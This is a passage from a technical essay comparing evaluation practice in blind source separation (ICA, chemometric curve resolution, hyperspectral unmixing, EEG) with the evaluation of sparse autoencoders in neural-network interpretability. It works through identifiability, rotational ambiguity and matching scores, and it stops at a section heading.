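# What interpretability benchmarks can learn from how source separation is evaluated

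## Mixed signals and neural network features: the common problem

Source separation is the task of recovering individual signals from measurements that mix them together. An audio engineer may want one voice from a recording of several people talking, and a neuroscientist may want the activity of one patch of cortex from electrodes that each pick up signals from most of the head. Analysts of satellite images separate the signals of different materials within a pixel, and chemists separate those of different compounds in a solution. When both the sources and the way they mix are unknown, the task is called blind source separation.

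Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. Much of their work assumes that these numbers are also mixtures, each a sum of many features that stand for properties of the input. The usual tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large set of candidate features from examples. It is hard to tell whether these candidates are the right ones. Chemists have faced that question since the 1970s and audio researchers since the 1990s, and their tests are worth borrowing to the extent that the two problems match.

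### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room with two people speaking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on how far each microphone is from each speaker. In matrix form, with a term for whatever the model leaves out, this is

x = As + noise

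Here x is the measurement, s holds the sources, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A lists how strongly one source reaches each microphone.

Suppose the rows of A are (2, 3) and (2, 1), and at some instant the voices have the values 1 and 2. The microphones then read 8 and 4. Inverting A recovers 1 and 2 from these readings, but if A is unknown, estimating the voices requires many readings and an assumption about the sources. Independent component analysis (ICA), the method Hyvärinen and Oja describe, assumes that the sources are statistically independent and don't follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Sums of independent signals tend to look more Gaussian than the signals themselves, so ICA estimates the voices by finding the combinations of microphone readings that look least Gaussian. It can't determine the voices' original order, sign or scale.

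In a real room, each microphone also picks up echoes, which are delayed copies of every voice, so a single weight per voice isn't enough. *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (Araki, Ito et al., 2025) describes the standard solution, which is to cut the recording into short windows and split each window into frequencies. Within one frequency, the simple model approximately holds again. However, the voices can come out in a different order at each frequency, so they then have to be matched across frequencies.

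Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) explains why the same model fits. Small patches of cortex produce fields that spread through the head almost instantly and add up linearly at the electrodes, along with signals from eye blinks, neck muscles, the heartbeat and loose electrode contacts. Here, a column of A is a scalp map, which shows how strongly one source appears at each electrode. Each neuronal source reaches most or all of the electrodes, as *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Clustering IC Topographies of EEGs* points out, so no single electrode records any of these sources in isolation.

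A hyperspectral camera measures the light from each pixel in many narrow bands of wavelength. A satellite pixel can be around 30 metres wide on the ground, according to *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026), and so usually contains more than one material. The spectra of the pure materials are called endmembers, and the share of each material in a pixel is its abundance. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives the example of a pixel with 30% grass and 70% road surface, whose spectrum is 0.3 times the grass spectrum plus 0.7 times the road spectrum. Two constraints apply here that don't apply to a microphone recording. No material can cover a negative area, and the abundances in a pixel add up to one. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) restricts this linear model to scenes where the materials lie in separate patches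 and the light meets only one of them. The model fails when light bounces from one object to another on its way to the camera.

Chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, has an older version of this problem. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* describes how Lawton and Sylvestre set out in the 1970s to recover the pure spectra and concentrations of two compounds from ultraviolet measurements of their mixtures. They relied on the Lambert-Beer law, under which the light a mixture absorbs is the sum of what its components absorb, each in proportion to its concentration. *Flexible Implementation of the Trilinearity Constraint in Multivariate Curve Resolution* (Zhang and Tauler, 2022) uses the same model, writing the measurements as a product of concentrations and pure spectra, usually with the constraint that neither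 can be negative.

The notation can confuse anyone reading across these fields. Hyperspectral papers often write A for the abundances, and chemists write S for the pure spectra, so each letter can stand for the factor that the other letter represents in x = As. The table uses x = As throughout, and its last row anticipates the sparse autoencoder.

| Field | One measurement x | A column of A | The values in s |
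| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | Microphone readings at one instant | How strongly one voice reaches each microphone | The voices at that instant |
| EEG | Electrode voltages at one instant | Scalp map of one source | Activity of the sources |
| Hyperspectral imaging | Spectrum of one pixel | Spectrum of one pure material | Abundances in the pixel |
| Chemometrics | Spectrum of one sample | Spectrum of one pure compound | Concentrations in the sample |
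| Network with an SAE | Activation vector for one token | Decoder direction of one latent | Activations of the latents |

An audio engineer mostly wants s and can discard A once the voices are separated. In the other rows, people usually want both, so a score that measures only one factor can miss errors in the other.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, where a feature might be "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In matrix form this is x = As, where x is the activation vector, the columns of A are the feature directions and s holds the feature values. Only this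 sum is linear. Whether a text mentions a dog is a complicated function of its words, which the network has to compute before it can add the result to the sum.

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read features directly off individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores an explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In one experiment, a tiny network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored more than two.

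The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable when few features are active at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false signals. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to several things even in a network with enough room for all its features.

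### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(Ex + b)
x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Training adjusts everything to make a loss small. In the original form the loss is

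‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z weighted by λ. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but a count gives almost no gradient to train on.

D corresponds to A in the mixing model, and z corresponds to s. The encoder corresponds to the inverse matrix in the two-microphone example, except that it is nonlinear. SAE training usually holds the columns of D at length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink z and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser. Hyvärinen and Oja fix the variance of each source at one to remove the same freedom to rescale A and s against each other.

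*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the SAE as classical sparse coding applied to network activations instead of images or audio, so its resemblance to source separation is not a coincidence. SAEs are faster than older sparse coding methods because an encoder gives its answer in one pass, whereas the older methods solve a new optimisation problem for every data point.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity or choose the active latents.

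- ReLU SAEs use the loss above and set negative values to zero; the penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be on.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each input and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep k values per input on average over a batch, so some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave any value above it unchanged.
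- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone, then from a larger set and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder; they pick the latent that best fits the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left.

### More sources than measurements

Audio researchers call a mixture determined when there are as many microphones as sources, and underdetermined, or overcomplete in the language of sparse coding, when there are more sources than microphones. The two-microphone room is determined, and so is EEG as ICA usually treats it. Delorme and colleagues, for example, recorded 71 channels and extracted 71 components. The chemists' problem is easier still, because Zhang and Tauler's model has far fewer compounds than wavelengths. Networks in superposition are underdetermined, because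 they represent more features than they have dimensions.

In a determined mixture, knowing A is enough to recover s from x, because A can be inverted. An overcomplete A has no inverse, so even knowing A exactly isn't enough. For example, suppose three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. These directions sum to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount doesn't change the activation vector x. The values (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) therefore produce the same x. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which favours (1, 0, 0). If the true values were (3, 2, 2), a sparse method would reconstruct x perfectly but report only the first feature as active.

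The decoder also has to be nonlinear. Two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂. If only one of them is active and neither can be negative, the sign of x shows which one it is and the size of x gives its value, so a ReLU decoder can recover both features. Shi and colleagues report that as the features get rarer, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder fails to explain goes to zero, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In larger spaces, linear decoding also takes more dimensions. A single linear map that recovers every combination of nonzero features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of nonzero features, while sparse optimisation can recover them with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

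Audio separation can also be overcomplete. Most music comes in stereo, with two channels but more than two instruments. Araki and colleagues describe a common remedy, which assumes that a single instrument dominates at each moment and frequency and assigns that part of the recording to it. This is close to the sparsity assumption behind SAEs, so separating music is probably more like the network problem than separating two voices recorded by two microphones is. But audio researchers often treat the number of sources as known, even in "blind" work, while nobody knows how many features a language model has. Researchers choose the width of an SAE, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that this width is always smaller than the true number of features.

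Researchers have also tried ICA itself on networks. Barez and colleagues point out two drawbacks, that classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions and that network features may not be independent. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, nevertheless applied it to a million activations from each layer of three language models. When they tested how well a handful of components could detect a labelled concept, ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs. However, it returns a compact set of useful directions and can't list more features than there are dimensions.

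### A good reconstruction of the wrong parts

A decomposition can reconstruct the data well and still have the wrong parts. In the simplest case, we take the two microphone recordings themselves as the sources, so A is the identity matrix. The reconstruction is then perfect, but the voices are still mixed.

An SAE's sparsity requirement rules out answers that crude, but subtler ones are still possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from features they chose, so they could check whether several kinds of SAE learned those features. Matching Pursuit SAEs used the overlaps between feature directions to improve their reconstruction without learning the features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite reconstructing poorly. Other common scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions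 had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Audio researchers can usually settle such questions by making the mixture themselves. They record voices separately, add the recordings together, and compare the output of a separation method with the originals. Interpretability researchers can't do this with a real language model, because its features were never separate. Training produced them inside the network, if there is a definite set of them at all, and there is no list of them to compare against. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data for this reason, and they considered three working definitions of a feature without committing to any.

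A language model is more like a living brain than a music recording in that we have no true sources to compare with the components we recover. Delorme and colleagues had the same problem with EEG, but they could use physics to judge their components, because we know roughly what pattern a small patch of cortex should make on the scalp. Interpretability researchers have no comparable account of what a feature's direction should look like.

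## Which decompositions the data can single out

A model is identifiable if the data and our assumptions allow only one set of sources, apart from harmless differences. We can ask whether this holds even without knowing the true sources. If it doesn't, two researchers can fit the same measurements equally well with different sources, and they can't tell which of them is right by collecting more measurements of the same kind.

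A method can single out one decomposition and still be wrong if the data violate its assumptions. Independent component analysis (ICA) has only one solution when its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the sources are independent. Two people who take turns speaking don't produce independent signals, so the most independent-looking components may not be their voices. Identifiability therefore always depends on the assumptions.

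### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources because the mixing model itself leaves them open. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds one more ambiguity of this kind, since a constant can be moved from a source into an offset. An engineer separating voices has still recovered them if they come out in the wrong order and at half volume. A chemist cares more about scale, because it determines the concentrations, but one sample of known concentration is enough to fix it.

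Blending the sources does more damage. For any invertible matrix T,

As = (AT⁻¹)(Ts)

so the mixing matrix AT⁻¹ and the sources Ts fit the measurements exactly as well as A and s do. If T only reorders and rescales, nothing is lost. Any other T makes at least one new source a blend of old ones, and an extra assumption has to rule it out.

### Why ICA needs non-Gaussian sources

ICA rules out blends by requiring the sources to be independent. This fails when two of them are Gaussian. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to

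exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance of the point (s₁, s₂) from the origin. Rotating the axes by any angle leaves it unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees, combined with a change of sign, gives

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

and u and v are again independent Gaussians with variance one. They pass every statistical test that s₁ and s₂ pass, so no amount of data can reveal which pair is the original.

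If each source is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. The sum u reaches its maximum, √2, only at the corner where both sources equal 1, and there v must be zero. The value of u therefore limits the values v can take, so the two aren't independent and ICA can reject them.

The general result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) restates. If two weighted sums of independent sources are independent of each other, then every source with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source therefore can't contribute to two independent components. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, since there is no other Gaussian to mix it with. So when there are as many sources as measurements, ICA is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

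The same paper also covers the case that matters for superposition, where there are more sources than measurements. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the data still determine A as long as no two of its columns are parallel. Network features should easily meet the non-Gaussian requirement, because a feature that is zero on most inputs is far from Gaussian. Independence is harder to meet, since a feature for French text and a feature for mentions of Paris presumably tend to occur together. Even if A is known, that alone is not enough to recover s when there are more sources than measurements.

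Researchers have applied this theory to neural networks, but only for determined mixtures, not for superposition. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies Comon's 1994 theorem to concepts inside a trained network. If the network's representation is an invertible linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map that makes the components independent recovers the concepts, up to order and scale.

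### Rotational ambiguity in chemistry

Chemists usually can't assume independence, because one compound in a reaction is used up as another forms. They rely mainly on the fact that concentrations and absorption can't be negative. Their model is D = CS, where each row of C lists the concentrations in one sample and each row of S is the spectrum of one pure compound. Inserting T gives

D = CS = (CT⁻¹)(TS)

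Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, although T doesn't have to be a rotation. An example with two compounds shows how it gets past the non-negativity constraint. Let

T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]
T⁻¹ = [[1.125, −0.125], [−0.125, 1.125]]

The first of the new spectra TS is 90% of the first compound's spectrum plus 10% of the second's, and the other is the reverse, so neither can be negative. A sample with concentrations (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.125, 0.875) in the new description, and these values are also non-negative and add up to one. Multiplying them by the new spectra gives exactly the same measurement, so a chemist who knew only that both factors are non-negative would have no reason to prefer the true answer.

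A single sample that contains only the first compound rules out this T, because its concentrations (1, 0) would become (1.125, −0.125), and a concentration can't be negative. More generally, suppose the concentrations in every sample add up to one and T blends a fraction a of each spectrum into the other. The new concentrations stay non-negative as long as each compound makes up at least a fraction a of every sample. If each compound makes up at least 20% of every sample, a can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

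Pure samples don't close off every alternative by themselves. We can also run the change backwards, using T⁻¹S for the spectra and CT for the concentrations. The pure sample then becomes (0.9, 0.1), which is allowed. The first new spectrum is 1.125 times the first compound's spectrum minus 0.125 times the second's, and this is non-negative unless the second compound absorbs more than nine times as strongly as the first at some wavelength. There are two ways to exclude this as well:

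- If the chemist knows which samples are pure, they can require those samples to stay pure, and then T can only rescale.
- If each compound also has a wavelength at which it alone absorbs, T can't have negative entries. The pure samples already prevent T⁻¹ from having any, and the only non-negative matrices with non-negative inverses are those that reorder and rescale.

Analysts of hyperspectral images often make the corresponding assumption, called the pure-pixel condition, that every material completely fills at least one pixel. All other pixels are then weighted averages of the pure ones, so the pure pixels are the corners of the cloud of data points, and the endmembers are unique if none of them is a mixture of the others. The backwards alternative fails because its endmembers lie outside the cloud and match no pixel. If the condition is false, a method that picks out the corners will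 still return pixels, but they will be mixtures. This is a realistic worry when pixels are 30 metres wide and a material occurs only in small patches.

### Reporting a range of solutions

Many chemists deal with the ambiguity by adding assumptions until their software returns one answer. They may assume, for example, that each concentration rises and falls only once, or that the reaction follows a known rate equation. Others compute every answer that fits. According to *On the ambiguity underlying multivariate curve resolution methods*, by Sawall, Schröder and colleagues, Lawton and Sylvestre did this for two compounds in 1971, and Borgen and Kowalski extended the method to three in 1985. The set of all answers is now called the area of feasible solutions.

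The set of feasible decompositions can be computed because the search space is small. One example in Sawall and colleagues has two compounds and 82 spectra with 1,951 channels each, so C and S together have 4,066 entries. But any two exact decompositions into two compounds are related by a 2 × 2 matrix T, which has only four entries. If we ignore order and scale, one number is enough to describe each possible spectrum. The feasible spectra then form two intervals on a line, one for each compound.

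With three compounds, each possible spectrum and each measured sample is a point in a plane. A candidate spectrum is feasible if it is non-negative and can form a triangle with two other non-negative spectra that encloses all the samples. Every sample is then a mixture of the three spectra in non-negative amounts. A chemist can translate the feasible region back into a band of curves to see which parts of a spectrum the data determine.

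Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, described a more economical method, later released as the MCR-BANDS software. It starts from one feasible solution and measures how much of the total signal a given compound accounts for:

fₖ = ‖cₖsₖ‖ / ‖CS‖

Here cₖ is the compound's column of concentrations and sₖ is its spectrum. Within the constraints, an optimiser searches for the T that maximises fₖ, and then for the T that minimises it. For N compounds this takes 2N searches, each over the N² entries of T. Each compound then has a maximum and a minimum profile instead of a single estimate.

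The gap between them depends heavily on what else the chemist knows. Tauler found that non-negativity narrows the bands considerably but usually isn't enough for a unique solution. Knowing that a compound is absent from certain samples, or doesn't absorb in part of the spectrum, narrows them much further and sometimes leaves only a single curve. The remaining range of profiles can also make a predicted concentration uncertain, and Olivieri (2022) explains how to estimate that uncertainty in *Evaluation of the ambiguity in second-order analytical calibration*.

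These ranges can miss some feasible profiles. With two compounds and no noise, the profiles with the largest and smallest fₖ enclose all the others, but with three or more compounds they don't always. Neymeyr, Golshan, Tauler and colleagues point this out in *Does the signal contribution function attain its extrema on the boundary*, where they construct a three-compound example in which a profile that maximises fₖ lies inside the feasible region and not on its edge.

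Noise can also leave the data with no exact non-negative solution. Sawall, Kubis and colleagues, in *Handling experimental data in FACPACK*, analysed infrared spectra of three rhodium compounds. The data were fairly clean, but the feasible region was empty until they allowed small negative values, up to about 1% of the peak for concentrations and 0.1% for spectra. If the tolerance is too large, the constraint stops excluding anything. The reported range therefore depends partly on the tolerance the analyst chooses.

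### A third dimension in the data

Sometimes chemists can avoid rotational ambiguity by measuring differently. In fluorescence spectroscopy, they can illuminate a sample at many wavelengths and record the light it emits at many others, which gives a whole table of numbers for each sample. The tables for several samples form a three-way block of data. The standard model for it is parallel factor analysis, or PARAFAC, which writes the table for sample i as

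Xᵢ = E diag(cᵢ) F

The columns of E are the compounds' emission spectra, the rows of F are their excitation spectra, and diag(cᵢ) is a diagonal matrix of their concentrations in sample i. Only the concentrations can change between samples.

If we insert T as before, the middle matrix becomes T diag(cᵢ) T⁻¹, and it has to stay diagonal for every sample. Take the same T and two samples with concentrations (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first sample raises no objection, because its middle matrix is still the identity. For the second, the middle matrix becomes

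[[0.9875, 0.1125], [−0.1125, 2.0125]]

The off-diagonal entries would pair one compound's emission with the other's excitation, which the model does not allow. That rules out this T without requiring non-negativity or a pure sample. If both samples had contained the compounds in the same ratio, the ambiguity would have remained.

In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for the decomposition to be unique up to order and scale. Each of the three factors has a largest number k such that every set of k of its columns is linearly independent. With R compounds, the decomposition is unique if these three numbers add up to at least 2R + 2. For two compounds the threshold is 6, so it is enough that the two profiles in each factor are not proportional. This is a mild requirement, but the data must also follow the three-way model, which chemists check with diagnostics such as core consistency.

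A network's activations don't have such a third dimension. To add one, we would need several conditions between which every feature changed only in overall strength, keeping the same direction and the same pattern across inputs.

### Conditions for sparse dictionaries

SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Suppose we know the dictionary D and that at most k latents are active on any input. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation vector, then D(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, each vector has only one such code. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the previous section meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. With k = 2, if negative values are allowed, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same vector.

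When the reconstruction is inexact, the columns also have to be well separated. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ well below one. In other words, any small group of columns must be nearly orthogonal. Checking this directly is hopeless for a realistic SAE, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active latents out of 4,096.

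Learning D from data also requires each feature to appear with different combinations of other features. If two features are always active together, their contributions lie in a plane that many pairs of directions span, so sparsity does not favor the true pair.

How sparse the features need to be depends on the method. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one of their examples, three features have the values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the last two point in opposite directions, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE assigns the features the values (0.5, 0.2, 0). These reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now has a lower value than the first, and the third is zero.

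Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal SAE is unique and recovers the features exactly in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input has two at once. The equivalent in chemistry is a set of samples that are nearly all pure. Language models probably don't meet this condition, since researchers commonly allow dozens of active latents per token. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that their training algorithm recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures drawn from their statistical model. Real activations may not fit that model.

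### Toward identifiable sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these conditions to SAEs. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, the paper calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This is weaker than recovering the true features, because every run could make the same mistake. But if two runs differ by more than order and sign, they can't both have found the true features.

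In their abstract, they claim a theoretical proof that SAEs are highly unstable, but their theorem is narrower. It shows that a dictionary exists for which any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents. The construction uses more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, with k = 2, a dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first two, and it is also the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active latents, so the TopK objective doesn't favor either. The theorem establishes that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that training produces dictionaries like this one. The evidence that real SAEs are unstable comes from repeated training runs.

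Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result, for which they relax the restricted isometry property. Instead of checking every possible set of latents, they require near-orthogonality only for the combined latents of any two inputs that actually occur. Two SAEs must then nearly agree if both meet this condition and four main others hold:

- The reconstruction error is small on every input.
- For each latent, some two inputs have that latent in common and no other.
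- For any two latents, some two inputs contain one each and have no active latents in common.
- Whenever a set of latents is active, their values vary enough to fill out all k dimensions.

The proof compares subspaces. Inputs that share a set of k active latents in one SAE span a k-dimensional subspace. The other SAE reconstructs the same inputs, so it must have a set of k latents that span nearly the same subspace. If two sets have only one latent in common, their subspaces meet in a single line, which is that latent's direction. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which identifies the corresponding latent. The remaining disagreement between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

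After their paper was accepted, the researchers formalised the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak, so the published theorem uses a stronger one.

The theorem explains why low error and well-separated directions should help, but it doesn't cover the paper's SAEs. With 40 active latents, the proof requires an error below 1% of the length of the longest input. The SAEs' typical error on activations from the language model Pythia-160M was around 40% of the input's length.

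The practical part of the work consists of three changes to a TopK SAE, added one after another.

1. The AbsTopK version keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value and allows them to be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite.
2. The iSAE adds a penalty during training when latents that are likely to be active together have overlapping directions.
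3. The iSAE-ME replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times, because a single step is often too crude to find the best code even for a good dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues trained each version repeatedly with different random seeds and matched the latents between each pair of runs. The table shows how similar the matched directions were and how much the sets of active latents overlapped, where 1 means complete agreement. The synthetic data have 4,096 randomly chosen planted directions in 768 dimensions.

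| Model | Active-latent overlap, synthetic data | Active-latent overlap, Pythia-160M | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly repeatable. To find out what made the simpler versions less repeatable, the researchers computed codes for the AbsTopK dictionaries with a slower, step-by-step algorithm instead of the trained encoder. The overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the instability came from the encoder.

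On real activations, the version that reconstructs best is also the least repeatable by both measures in the table. The simplest change, allowing negative values, helped most on Pythia. On the image model DINOv2, the iSAE had the highest overlap, at 0.585 against 0.519 for TopK. The researchers suspect that the optimisation is the problem, because the five-step encoder can produce good codes. The gains in stability did not reliably carry over to practical tests. When a few latents were used to detect known concepts in Pythia, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

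### What a range would require for an SAE

The chemists' habit of stating the conditions for a unique answer is the easiest to apply to SAEs. Nelson and colleagues' overlap measure takes little compute on a trained SAE, and it is just as easy to count how often one of two latents is active without the other. If a paper reported these numbers along with the reconstruction error, readers could judge how far any uniqueness theorem applies.

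Reporting the range of equally good answers would be even more informative, but the chemists' methods don't transfer directly. One obstacle is size, since an SAE with 4,096 latents would need 8,192 searches, each over nearly 17 million entries of T. A deeper obstacle is that T no longer describes all the alternatives. Chemists can use a single matrix because there are no more compounds than independent spectra, so the spectra determine the concentrations. With an overcomplete dictionary, the code for one input can change while the dictionary and all the other codes stay the same. Even with a fixed dictionary, finding the best code with at most k active latents is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. SAEs also never reconstruct perfectly, so researchers would have to decide how much extra error still counts as equally good, much as chemists decide how far below zero a concentration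 can go.

Training several SAEs with different seeds gives a sample of the possible solutions but not their limits, because training may never reach some solutions that fit just as well. A more modest calculation looks feasible, although it is a suggestion and not established practice. If the dictionary is fixed and the limit is on the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents, finding the largest and smallest values one latent can take on one input is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

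Suppose the vector (1.4, 1.4) must be reconstructed exactly from the four directions above, using non-negative activations. If the activations can sum to as much as 2.8, the first latent can take any value from 0 to 1.4, so it would be unwise to read much into its activation. If the sum can't exceed 2, the first latent must be zero and the code is unique. These ranges describe only the codes for a given dictionary, and the dictionary could still differ between training runs.

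## Matching recovered sources to known ones

Sometimes we know the true sources, because we recorded the voices separately or generated the data ourselves. Even then, the recovered sources come out in an arbitrary order and often with arbitrary signs and scales. A good score ignores these differences but penalises real errors, such as finding one source twice and missing another.

### Multiplying the two matrices

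ICA estimates an unmixing matrix W and multiplies the measurements x by it. Since x = As, where s is the vector of true sources and A is the mixing matrix, the recovered sources are WAs. Each entry of P = WA is the weight of one true source in one recovered source. If recovery is perfect, P has exactly one nonzero entry in every row and column. Additional nonzero entries mean that other true sources have leaked into a recovered one.

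The Amari index, which dates from the 1990s, adds up this leakage. ICA researchers still use it, for example in *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026), which defines it for d sources as

E = (1/2d) [ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1) ]

The first sum compares the entries in each row with the largest one in that row, and the second does the same for columns. The index is 0 for a perfect recovery and d − 1 if all entries have the same size. For example, let

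P = [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 1]]

Each row and each column contributes 0.2, so E = 0.8/4 = 0.2. Some papers leave out the factor of ½, which doubles every value.

Inter-symbol interference, a term from digital communications, is a similar score based on squares. Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*, give a version for single rows. Without echoes, it is

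ISIᵢ = (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ² − maxⱼ pᵢⱼ²) / maxⱼ pᵢⱼ²

which is 0.04 for both rows of the example. Looking only at rows can miss a duplicate. If both recovered voices are almost purely the first speaker's, each row has one large entry and both scores are close to zero. The column half of the Amari index catches this error, because the first speaker's column then has two large entries.

The Amari index isn't entirely indifferent to scale, as Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2012), in *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices*, point out. If we make the first recovered voice five times louder, the first row of P becomes (5, 1) and the index rises from 0.2 to 0.36, although the voice is the same. Researchers therefore rescale the recovered sources to equal variance first. Ilmonen and colleagues propose the minimum distance index instead, which searches for the reordering and rescaling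 C that brings P closest to the identity matrix I:

D = min_C ‖CP − I‖ / √(d − 1)

It runs from 0 to 1, and in this example it is 0.28 at either volume.

None of these scores works for overcomplete mixtures, because in general no matrix W separates the sources perfectly. In the first section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart, every row of WA sums to zero for any W. The two smaller entries in a row must cancel the largest one, so the leakage is at least as large as the signal. Even someone who knew A exactly couldn't get the Amari index below 0.5. An SAE's nonlinear encoder can avoid this limit, but then there is no W to put into the formula.

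### Comparing two directions

What we can still do is compare the columns of A with the columns of the SAE's decoder. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

Analysts of hyperspectral images convert this cosine into degrees and call the result the spectral angle. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to 18 degrees and a cosine of 0.99 to 8 degrees, so the angle makes differences between good matches easier to see. Factor analysts call the cosine itself Tucker's congruence coefficient, and chemists use it to compare profiles. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract the means first. *Spectral Mixture Decomposition by Least Dependent Component Analysis* applies the same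 formula to pure and estimated spectra and also uses the Amari index.

In SAE work, researchers often take the absolute value of the cosine, so that a direction and its opposite count as the same. This convention comes from ICA, where the sign is arbitrary. It fits less well if the latents can't be negative, because a latent that points in the opposite direction to a feature can never add that feature to the reconstruction, yet its absolute cosine is 1.

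### Pairing each source once

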